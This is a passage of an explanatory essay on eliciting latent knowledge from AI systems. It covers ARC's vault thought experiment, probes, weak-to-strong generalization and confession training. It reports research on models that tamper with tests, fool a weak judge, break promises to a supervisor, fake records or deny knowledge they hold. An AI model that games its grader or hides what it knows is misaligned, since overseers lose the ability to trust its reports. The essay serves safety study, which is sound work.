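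ARC then turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. They rely on a presumption of independence, the assumption that two things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, one can estimate the chance that two events both happen as

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and correct the estimate on learning of a connection between them. When it released a paper on how to make this kind of reasoning precise, the Alignment Research Center called the problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

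In the vault example, a heuristic argument might explain why a predictor expects to see a diamond on camera. The owners could then use the test described earlier to check whether the diamond appears for the normal reason, and they would not need a translator for all the predictor's concepts.

This was a large change in ARC's approach within a year, but it is debatable whether it was the kind of progress Christiano had in mind, since it replaced one unsolved problem with another. ELK is still unsolved, and by 2026 ARC had mostly set this test aside. Christiano's 50% estimate was about whether a solution exists, so five years without one doesn't refute it, but developers now take a bigger risk if they count on having a worst-case solution in time.

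## Whether real AI systems resemble the predictor in the problem

A method that fails on ARC's imaginary predictor might still work on the systems that companies build. How likely that is depends on how well those systems fit four assumptions in ARC's picture:

- The predictor has one model of the world, and works out what is happening there before it forecasts the video.
- It has beliefs that can differ from its outputs, and a reporter could find them.
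- A planner searches for the actions that the evaluator will score highest.
- The predictor may think in concepts that are alien to people.

### One model of the world

In ARC's description, the predictor first infers what is happening and then extracts a video from the result. The reporter reads the first stage. In the Bayes-net version, a single joint probability distribution covers everything the predictor models, from the location of the diamond to the voltage on a wire.

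Christiano and colleagues expected a trained model to be messier than the predictor in the problem, exploiting shortcuts, using different models in different situations, and perhaps relying on algorithms nobody has thought of. They still defend the example, arguing that an AI could reason this way about some things and that a realistic one probably will. They also think it would be odd for a reporter to work on realistic predictors but fail on this one, because it is easy to describe what an honest reporter would do here. Similar counterexamples applied to all the other simple predictors they tried.

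ARC saw no reason why messiness should make honesty easier to train, and suspected it would make it harder. That is plausible, but messiness could also affect which answers count as honest. Suppose a predictor forecasts most videos by tracking objects, but handles photographs taped over the lens with a separate shortcut that doesn't update its record of the diamond. One part of the predictor would register the photograph while another still represented the diamond as being on its pedestal. Even by ARC's criteria, it would be unclear whether the predictor knew the diamond was gone. Fewer of its wrong answers would count as dishonest, but the owners would be no safer unless they thought to ask about the camera.

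Language models fit the first assumption in part. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that their behavior comes partly from processing internal representations, not only from memorization. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, cites findings that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally and that language models have structured representations of time and space. But these representations are of particular things, and a network could contain many of them without combining them into a single model.

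### Whether there are beliefs to find

Some critics deny that language models have beliefs. Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Shanahan argued that a system that only predicts which words follow which has no notion of truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) replies that a system may track the truth because doing so helps it predict words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproducing and still produced creatures that track the truth about many things. ARC similarly infers that the predictor registers the photograph, even though the predictor's only task is to forecast a video. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject several skeptical arguments about the minds of language models but don't consider the data decisive.

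A model may have beliefs that are very hard to find. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe, and neither worked on sentences containing "not". They think the difficulty goes beyond those probes. Training a probe on labeled data requires statements whose truth nobody disputes. For those statements, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "true and commonly believed", so the probe could learn any of the three. A probe that tracked common belief would have much the same fault as ARC's human simulator.

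Other probes do without labels and look for consistency. They search for an internal signal that gives a statement x and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. But for any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

If P is "most people believe x", a signal for "true and commonly believed" passes the test as easily as a signal for truth.

Even an accurate probe might not be reading a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can forecast prices well by reversing his predictions, but her forecasts are not his beliefs, and he buys shares based on what he believes. A probe might similarly convert a model's internal activity into accurate answers that the model never uses. The vault's owners might not care, because accurate answers would protect the diamond either way. But they have nothing to compare the probe's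 answers with when a theft is undetectable, whereas the investor could find out that her uncle was unreliable by comparing his predictions with the market.

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a model deserves to be called a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
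- **Coherence:** it stays consistent when people rephrase a statement, negate it or combine it with others.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output, so altering it changes the model's behavior.

Uniformity matters most for ELK, because it would let people calibrate a reporter on subjects they understand and then use it on subjects they don't. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein reported weak evidence against uniformity. Other researchers had found that models seemed to represent truth differently for positive and negative statements about the same cities. If a model represents truth differently for different kinds of statements, it has beliefs in some sense, but there may be no single place in the model to read them.

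Later work is more encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards and found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Changing a model's activity along a probe's direction reliably changed its behavior, and training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. That consistency across subjects partly answers the doubt about uniformity, but researchers can check accuracy only where they know the answers.

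Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for beliefs in behavior instead of inside the network. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision a, they assumed that

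logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are constants for each question. As *Do LLMs have beliefs*, a post on Wilder's blog, explains, some such restriction is necessary because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behavior.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. This agrees with *The MASK Benchmark*, which found that larger models' stated beliefs passed consistency checks more often.

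Describing capable models as having beliefs helps predict what they do. But Smolin and Wilder infer a model's belief, z, from its outputs, and ELK concerns knowledge that the outputs don't reveal. A human simulator could also answer all 16 questions consistently, and z would then be the simulated human's belief.

A similar limit applies to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers ask each question five times and discard any question the assistant gets wrong. This is a sensible way to study a model that lies while playing a role, but it leaves out the case that worries ARC, in which the ordinary assistant is wrong about something the model has worked out correctly. Models trained to lie are closer to that case, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026)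 found that detectors relying on internal activity did much worse on them.

### Planners that try to please a grader

The vault's owners could install more cameras if a search exploits mistakes in their ratings. Christiano and colleagues call it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. They would rather keep the powerful search and use ELK to remove the incentive to tamper.

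Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that nobody should build such a system. He does not mention ELK, but his argument applies directly to ARC's picture. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticizes the strategy of solving outer alignment first and then inner alignment, which Christiano had described in an interview.

Turner's argument starts from the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option that looks best to be one whose value somebody has overestimated. If V(p) is how good plan p really is and e(p) is the grader's error, the planner sees only

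G(p) = V(p) + e(p)

A planner that picks the plan with the highest grade G, out of many, favors plans with a large positive error e. The effect is small when a person chooses among three research projects and might misjudge one because she is in a bad mood. It becomes extreme when a superintelligent planner searches an enormous number of plans, some of which would persuade or confuse the grader. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective will have inputs that score well for reasons unrelated to what people wanted to measure.

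He points out that simple goals don't help. Nobody knows how to write a grader that would safely lead such a planner to make diamonds or duplicate a strawberry, let alone serve human values. He concludes that the difficulty comes from having an AI optimize evaluations at all.

He illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike, but the second child gradually notices that his mother gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on. As he gets smarter, he finds more flaws like this in her ratings, which the first child has no reason to look for.

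Turner therefore wants developers to use rewards to shape an agent that cares about diamonds, without expecting the reward to perfectly describe what they want. He thinks human values also arose without anyone being aligned to a robust grader.

An agent that cares about diamonds has to recognize them in its predictions, and a plan might produce something that activates its diamond concept more strongly than a real diamond does. Turner raises this problem for an agent that searches every possible plan for the one that most activates its diamond concept. He answers that a sensible agent would not search that way. Avoiding such a search reduces the need for a robust concept but doesn't remove it, because a very capable agent will still consider many unusual plans and may unintentionally exploit errors in its concepts.

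ELK would also be useful under Turner's proposal. He doesn't object to using a grader in training to make an agent care about diamonds. If people reward a plan because they can't tell that the diamond is fake, they may teach the agent to care about the wrong thing. Truthful answers from a reporter would prevent that. The answers might not have to be perfect, since the agent would not be searching for the reporter's mistakes. A reporter that is right 99% of the time could be much more useful here than in ARC's vault.

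### How alien the concepts might be

The direct translator is simpler, and training is more likely to produce it, when an AI's concepts are easier to match to ours. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason for optimism. Anything that predicts the world with limited computation can save effort by treating a diamond as one object, since its atoms move together, and ignoring most of what the individual atoms do. Humans and AI systems might therefore develop similar concepts independently.

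Leo Gao suggested that if ELK is impossible in general, developers might manage by speeding up human science or by relying on AI systems that share human concepts. He was not very optimistic about existing methods for speeding up science. He saw a good argument for natural abstractions in language models, because human concepts are built into the language they learn from, but he had become less hopeful about shared concepts. He argued that with unlimited resources, the best way to predict the world would be something like simulating every air molecule, so human concepts must stop being optimal at some level of ability, beyond which an AI's concepts will get stranger and stranger.

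The hypothesis could thus hold for a while and fail before AI becomes dangerous. Gao warned that experiments might mislead people about this, because even if concepts become more natural as models grow, the trend could reverse before the models are powerful enough to matter. But his argument doesn't show when that would happen, since no foreseeable computer could simulate all the air in a room.

Researchers have tested a related idea. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Much of the evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair i, let T(i) be the 10 captions that a language model places closest to caption i, and let V(i) be the 10 images that a vision model places closest to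 image i. The score is the average overlap:

S = average over i of |T(i) ∩ V(i)| / 10

This score rose with the ability of the language model. Other measures, which compare the overall arrangement of the items, rose too.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the image-caption pairs and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and one common global measure of similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and the overlap of neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly place the same items close to each other, but not at the same distances.

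In a small collection, however, even an item's nearest neighbor may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared one vision model with one language model and found that the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million items. In a collection with many cars, the nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose for the vision model but a caption about the same make for the language model. The paper also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer came with greater agreement with vision models.

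The agreement that remains may not be purely local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) drew the shortest set of links connecting all the items in each model's representation. More capable models increasingly shared these links too, but the trend weakened when the distances had to match more closely. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the hypothesis requires much stricter agreement than an overlap of neighbors can establish.

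ELK requires fine distinctions, and two systems that both group diamonds with other jewels may still differ in how they separate a real diamond from a photograph of one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same reality.

Language models resemble each other much more closely than they resemble vision models. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models arranged captions within the same category, and the arrangements correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 even across model families. This supports the hope of reusing a reporter on a new language model. It is weaker evidence that the models use human concepts, because they learned from similar data and could share concepts that people lack.

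Comparisons with the brain give more direct evidence of how closely models resemble humans. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that if networks and brains both converge on one representation of reality, better models should match brains better. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) found that as a language model's linguistic abilities grew during training, its internal activity became better at predicting human brain activity. The researchers attribute the match to the model's abstraction of meaning rather than to its skill at predicting words. This supports the idea that learning language makes models more human in some respects, but it can't rule out Gao's reversal, because brain recordings give little guidance about concepts that no person has.

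According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have mostly studied convergence in vision and language, and have hardly explored it in models that predict the results of actions. This gap matters because the vault's predictor is a model of the second kind.

### Language models trained as agents

Companies now train models on human text, then train them further to carry out tasks. So far, ARC's assumption that the predictor uses alien concepts fits these agents less well than its other assumptions do. But most of the comparisons above involve models of text and images, so they don't show whether rewarding an agent for results makes its concepts less like human ones.

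The separate planner doesn't fit well either. A language-model agent typically writes its next action without first forecasting a video for every possible sequence of actions. The same network both predicts and plans, which makes cases like the matrix easier to handle.

Training still involves something like ARC's search. If people or a reward model rate the agent's work, gradient descent makes highly rated behavior more likely, including convincing fakes, even if the finished agent never thinks about its grader. Turner expects that agents probably won't end up mainly pursuing their own reward. If he is right, the third assumption describes how developers select an agent better than it describes how the agent thinks. A developer can still recreate ARC's planner by having the agent propose a thousand plans and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest.

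The assumption about beliefs describes the behavior of capable agents fairly well, but their design less well. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these agents have no separate store for beliefs. Belief, intent and the tendency to follow instructions overlap in the same internal activity, and a small change in context can redirect what an agent writes without any explicit change of belief that an overseer could track.

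An agent's beliefs also change as it works. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then had several copies continue separately from the same point and compared their beliefs. They found beliefs shifted meaningfully over the course of reasoning, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to one running copy and not to the model as a whole. ARC's reporter answers questions about a single forecast, but a reporter for an agent that works for hours would have to track beliefs that change many times. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a "thought log" that would record as many of a system's beliefs and desires as possible over time, and describes building one as highly nontrivial.

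## Whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones

In ARC's vault example, the owners can't tell from a reporter's training score whether it will stay honest on questions that people can't answer. Researchers working with real language models can learn more by withholding the correct answers during training. They train a model on easy questions or flawed answers, then grade its answers to questions its supervisor could not have answered.

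### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The experiment, which they ran at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions, mistakes included.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

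They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 80% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 67%.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. That is the most worrying result for alignment, because developers use models of human preferences to train their assistants.

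Burns and colleagues could often improve on this. One method rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked in all three settings.

A high PGR can hide the failure that worries ARC. Suppose the scores of 60, 80 and 90 come from 100 yes-or-no questions. The supervisor is wrong on 40 of them and the student on 20, but those 20 errors could fall in different places:

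| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 40 questions the supervisor gets wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Errors on the 60 questions the supervisor gets right | 0 | 12 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 80% | 56% |
| PGR | 67% | 67% |

The supervisor makes every error that student A makes, so it would never notice them. Student A is partly a human simulator, but its PGR is the same as student B's.

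Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often students agreed with their supervisor. Students trained in the plain way often had an agreement rate higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they had learned some of its errors. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires knowing the correct answers. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to imitate.

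The paper acknowledges that its experiment may be easier than the real problem in two ways. A future model will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, which makes imitating them easy, whereas GPT-4 may have learned little about how small models make mistakes. GPT-4 was also trained on text by people who could do these tasks, and knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit.

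*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) makes the second difference look more important. It examined hundreds of language-model checkpoints and found that students surpassed their supervisors only after enough pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This result guarantees no improvement for a perfect human simulator, which never disagrees with its teacher.

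Another approach is to discard the supervisor's bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this by using the weak supervising model's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct. That helps when one model teaches another, but developers have no comparable record of a human supervisor's thinking.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that can give the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. For example, when "Bob" appears, the model should call a sum correct if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models.

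They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. A probe could learn to detect either what is true or what the model is about to output, since the two match on Alice's questions. The main test used the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the two differ.

The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's. Its AUROC was 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one trained on Alice's scored 0.87. An anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions also distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

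This is good evidence that learning to give false answers doesn't necessarily erase a model's knowledge of the true ones, and that a probe can carry over from easy questions to hard ones. But on a set of science questions, the best kind of probe recovered only 40% of the gap, and probes on a network's later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead of the truth.

The researchers also created the false answers by lightly retraining models that had already learned the true ones. When they retrained whole networks instead of adding a small set of adjustments, the best recovery fell from 76% to 69%. ARC's human simulator would instead develop during ordinary training, and it might rely on a predictor whose concepts are much stranger than addition.

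Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, went further by training models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. Here too, the researchers had planted the secret, so they could tell when an auditor had found it.

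### A vault written in Python

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, built the experiment closest to ARC's story. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four datasets, and in one of them each example is a short computer program. The program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber each take a few actions. Three measurements follow: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

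All three measurements can be wrong at once. In one program, the protector rewrites the code that reports the shine and the description, and then the robber takes the diamond and leaves behind a rock that is just as hard. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to turn it into a detector that can tell a real diamond from a faked one. The researchers give the detector 5,000 "trusted" programs, which use only simple actions that can't fool every measurement. They also give it 20,000 other programs, about 10% of which are successful fakes, without labeling which ones are fake.

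Some methods use failed tampering as training data. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something odd has probably happened, so a probe can learn from these cases to recognize tampering. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to matching a probe trained on the true answers.

In another dataset, an AI in a story has to reach a profit target and may fake its bank records. The method that looks for failed tampering did best there but still scored far below the ceiling, and some of the simpler methods tended to rate fakes above genuine successes. No new method did better than the baselines at telling whether a program that passes its tests is really correct.

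Roger and colleagues call the diamond programs their least realistic dataset, so results on them are weak evidence that real tampering will be detectable. The best method also needs examples of failed tampering to learn from, and an AI that tampers only when it can fool every sensor would leave none.

### Doing without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no human answers at all. Their method looks for the set of true-or-false labels D that makes the most sense to the model as a whole, and gives it a score

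U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "true". α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), the model could often get a high score by labeling everything "true".

The search starts by giving random labels to a few questions, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on its own labels.

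This worked about as well as training on correct labels. Accuracy at checking solutions to math problems was 77%, compared with 78% for correct labels, and accuracy at telling true answers from common misconceptions was 91%, compared with 92%. The second result is some evidence against a simple human simulator, because a model that imitated an average person would have marked the misconceptions as true, but one that imitated a well-informed person could have done just as well.

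The researchers also tried a task that people are bad at, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time and the model about 80%, the same as after training on correct labels. They then used their method to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched a version trained with human preference labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code.

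The method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. ARC has almost the opposite worry, that something other than the truth might stand out more. For example, labeling every question about the vault with what a person would conclude from the video would also be coherent.

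Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this kind of failure. They compared methods that use no labels with probes trained on easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The tests were harder than usual in three ways:

- **Distracting features.** A prompt might mention a character who agrees with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Other tests used politicians' statements that differed in political leaning as well as in accuracy.
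- **Unbalanced examples.** In a set of computer commands, 99% or even 100% of the training examples were harmless, and the method had to recognize malicious ones later.
- **Questions without a clear answer.** Political opinions appeared among the math problems, and a good method would be confident only about the math.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. When the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining methods helped only somewhat. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, were small by 2026 standards and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so stronger models might do better.

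*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such methods work if the pretrained model's predictions are a good approximation of the process that produced the data. That is plausible for school mathematics, but much less so for a theft that uses physics nobody has written about.

### Rewarding confessions

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the original answer, so the model can keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

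In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of misbehavior that went unconfessed was higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved half the time, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehavior.

A further experiment used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after a sentence that wasn't 12 words long. Yet its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

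Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing probabilities. On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so training rewards the trick. Once it has cheated, it can easily show how. If h is the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and d the chance that it accepts a false denial, training favors honesty whenever

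h > d

In ARC's hardest cases this inequality could fail. The judge would see a video of a safe diamond, so it would readily accept a denial. If the theft relied on physics that nobody understands, the judge might not be able to verify an admission even when shown the evidence. Confessions are thus most promising for cheating that is hard to find but easy to recognize once pointed out, which may include much real misbehavior.

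Like ARC's reporter, the confession comes from the same network as the answer, so it can draw on everything the network computed along the way. But it covers only what the overseers ask about. Barak and colleagues also found that most failures to confess happened when the model was confused and did not realize it had done anything wrong. ARC would not count those failures as dishonest.

### Learning to please the grader

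Training also encourages models to learn what their graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how much a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards affect its behavior. They call this influence reward-seeking.

Normally, a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Putting these claims in the prompt might not have worked, because the model could have disbelieved them or recognized that it was being tested.

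They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run with no safety training. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
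| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result. The researchers also tested whom the models sided with when two of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) disagreed about a harmless choice of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models sided more and more with the grader, while their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

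Rewarding a model for cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed programming tests by tampering with them. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's programming style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the effect grew only from 2 points to 15.

A reward-seeker is much like ARC's human simulator. If it believes a person will grade its answers, its best strategy on a hard question is to say what that person would believe.

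But a human simulator doesn't have to be trying to please anyone. Højmark and colleagues tested models' actions, not their reports about hidden facts, and told the models what the grader wanted. Their results therefore show that training can produce the motive to simulate a human, but not that a model has used this strategy to hide something its overseers couldn't check.

The evidence comes mostly from one training run and short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. Safety training might reduce the effect. It might also teach a reward-seeker what graders want to see, so the model would do well on safety tests without changing its aims.

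The 9% figure supports OpenAI's work on confessions, since a model that is convinced its grader rewards honesty will mostly be honest. But this honesty depends on what the model believes about its grader, and a capable model may eventually notice that the grader rewards whatever looks honest.

### What an answer key can't test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. Burns and colleagues had correct labels, Mallen and colleagues knew what Alice would say, and Redwood's researchers could check whether a program's vault held a diamond. Mallen and colleagues say they could not use questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have had nothing to measure progress against. Researchers can therefore only infer whether a method works on questions nobody can check.

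ARC's builder-breaker game shows why honesty on easy questions might not carry over to hard ones. Like the reporter that simulates an ideal observer, a reporter could pass any of these tests by simulating someone who has the answer key. Another danger is that a reward-seeking model that can tell which questions have a key might be honest only on those.

Good answers can also come from bad reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models whose training scores level off quickly tend to memorize answers and often write reasoning that doesn't support their answers. Evaluating the hard task itself is most of the original ELK problem, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that researchers need better ways to do it before they rely on training with easy tasks.

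One reply from researchers who favor experiments is that science often extrapolates, and that they can measure how a method's results change as the gap between student and supervisor grows. Burns and colleagues did this with models whose training computation differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. These trends are useful, but it is hard to know which one an untested task would follow.

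Another reply is that a method can be useful without being perfect. Mallen and colleagues point out that even a probe no more accurate than other sources helps if its errors differ from theirs. In the example with 100 questions, student B shares only eight errors with its supervisor, so checking every disagreement would leave eight mistakes, compared with 20 for student A.

One alignment researcher compared dismissing such work to dismissing early neural networks as shallow pattern matching. He argued that the skeptics were right about the networks' faults but wrong to conclude that the networks were no progress toward real intelligence. He also thought that research on when networks generalize was closely related to ELK. A critic answered that almost none of this research would still be relevant to AI much smarter than people. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss easy experiments,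 but it can't show which of them will matter later.

Experiments give stronger evidence against a method than for one. If a method mistakes political leaning for truth on questions researchers can check, they have no reason to trust it on questions they can't. Researchers can also look for answers that don't depend on human judgment, as Wen and colleagues did by using blog authors' own statements of their gender. A forecast that nobody can judge today may be easy to check in a year. Such questions would test models well beyond what their supervisors know, although for a theft that is never discovered, researchers would still have no known answer to check against.

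## Whether a model's knowledge can be read from its internals

A model's internal activity may contain the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one, so researchers also try to read that activity directly. In ARC's vault example, the reporter likewise reads the predictor's computation. The tools now range from small probes to language models that describe another model's activity in sentences. With each tool, researchers have to find out whether they are reading the model's knowledge or something correlated with it.

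### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that needs no human answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has five steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
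2. Give both texts to a language model and record its internal activity on each as a list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't just detect the last word.
4. Train a probe to turn the activity into a probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
5. Answer "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half.

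Nobody tells the probe which answers are correct. Training minimizes a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could give every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalizes that.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
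| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy.

Across 10 sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over the five models that had not already trained on most of those sets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time.

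Another test, closer to ELK, checked whether a model would keep giving wrong answers if its prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were not misled, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, which read the same model's activity, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activity still contained right answers that the model had stopped giving, at least for questions that people can easily check.

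### Why consistency is not enough

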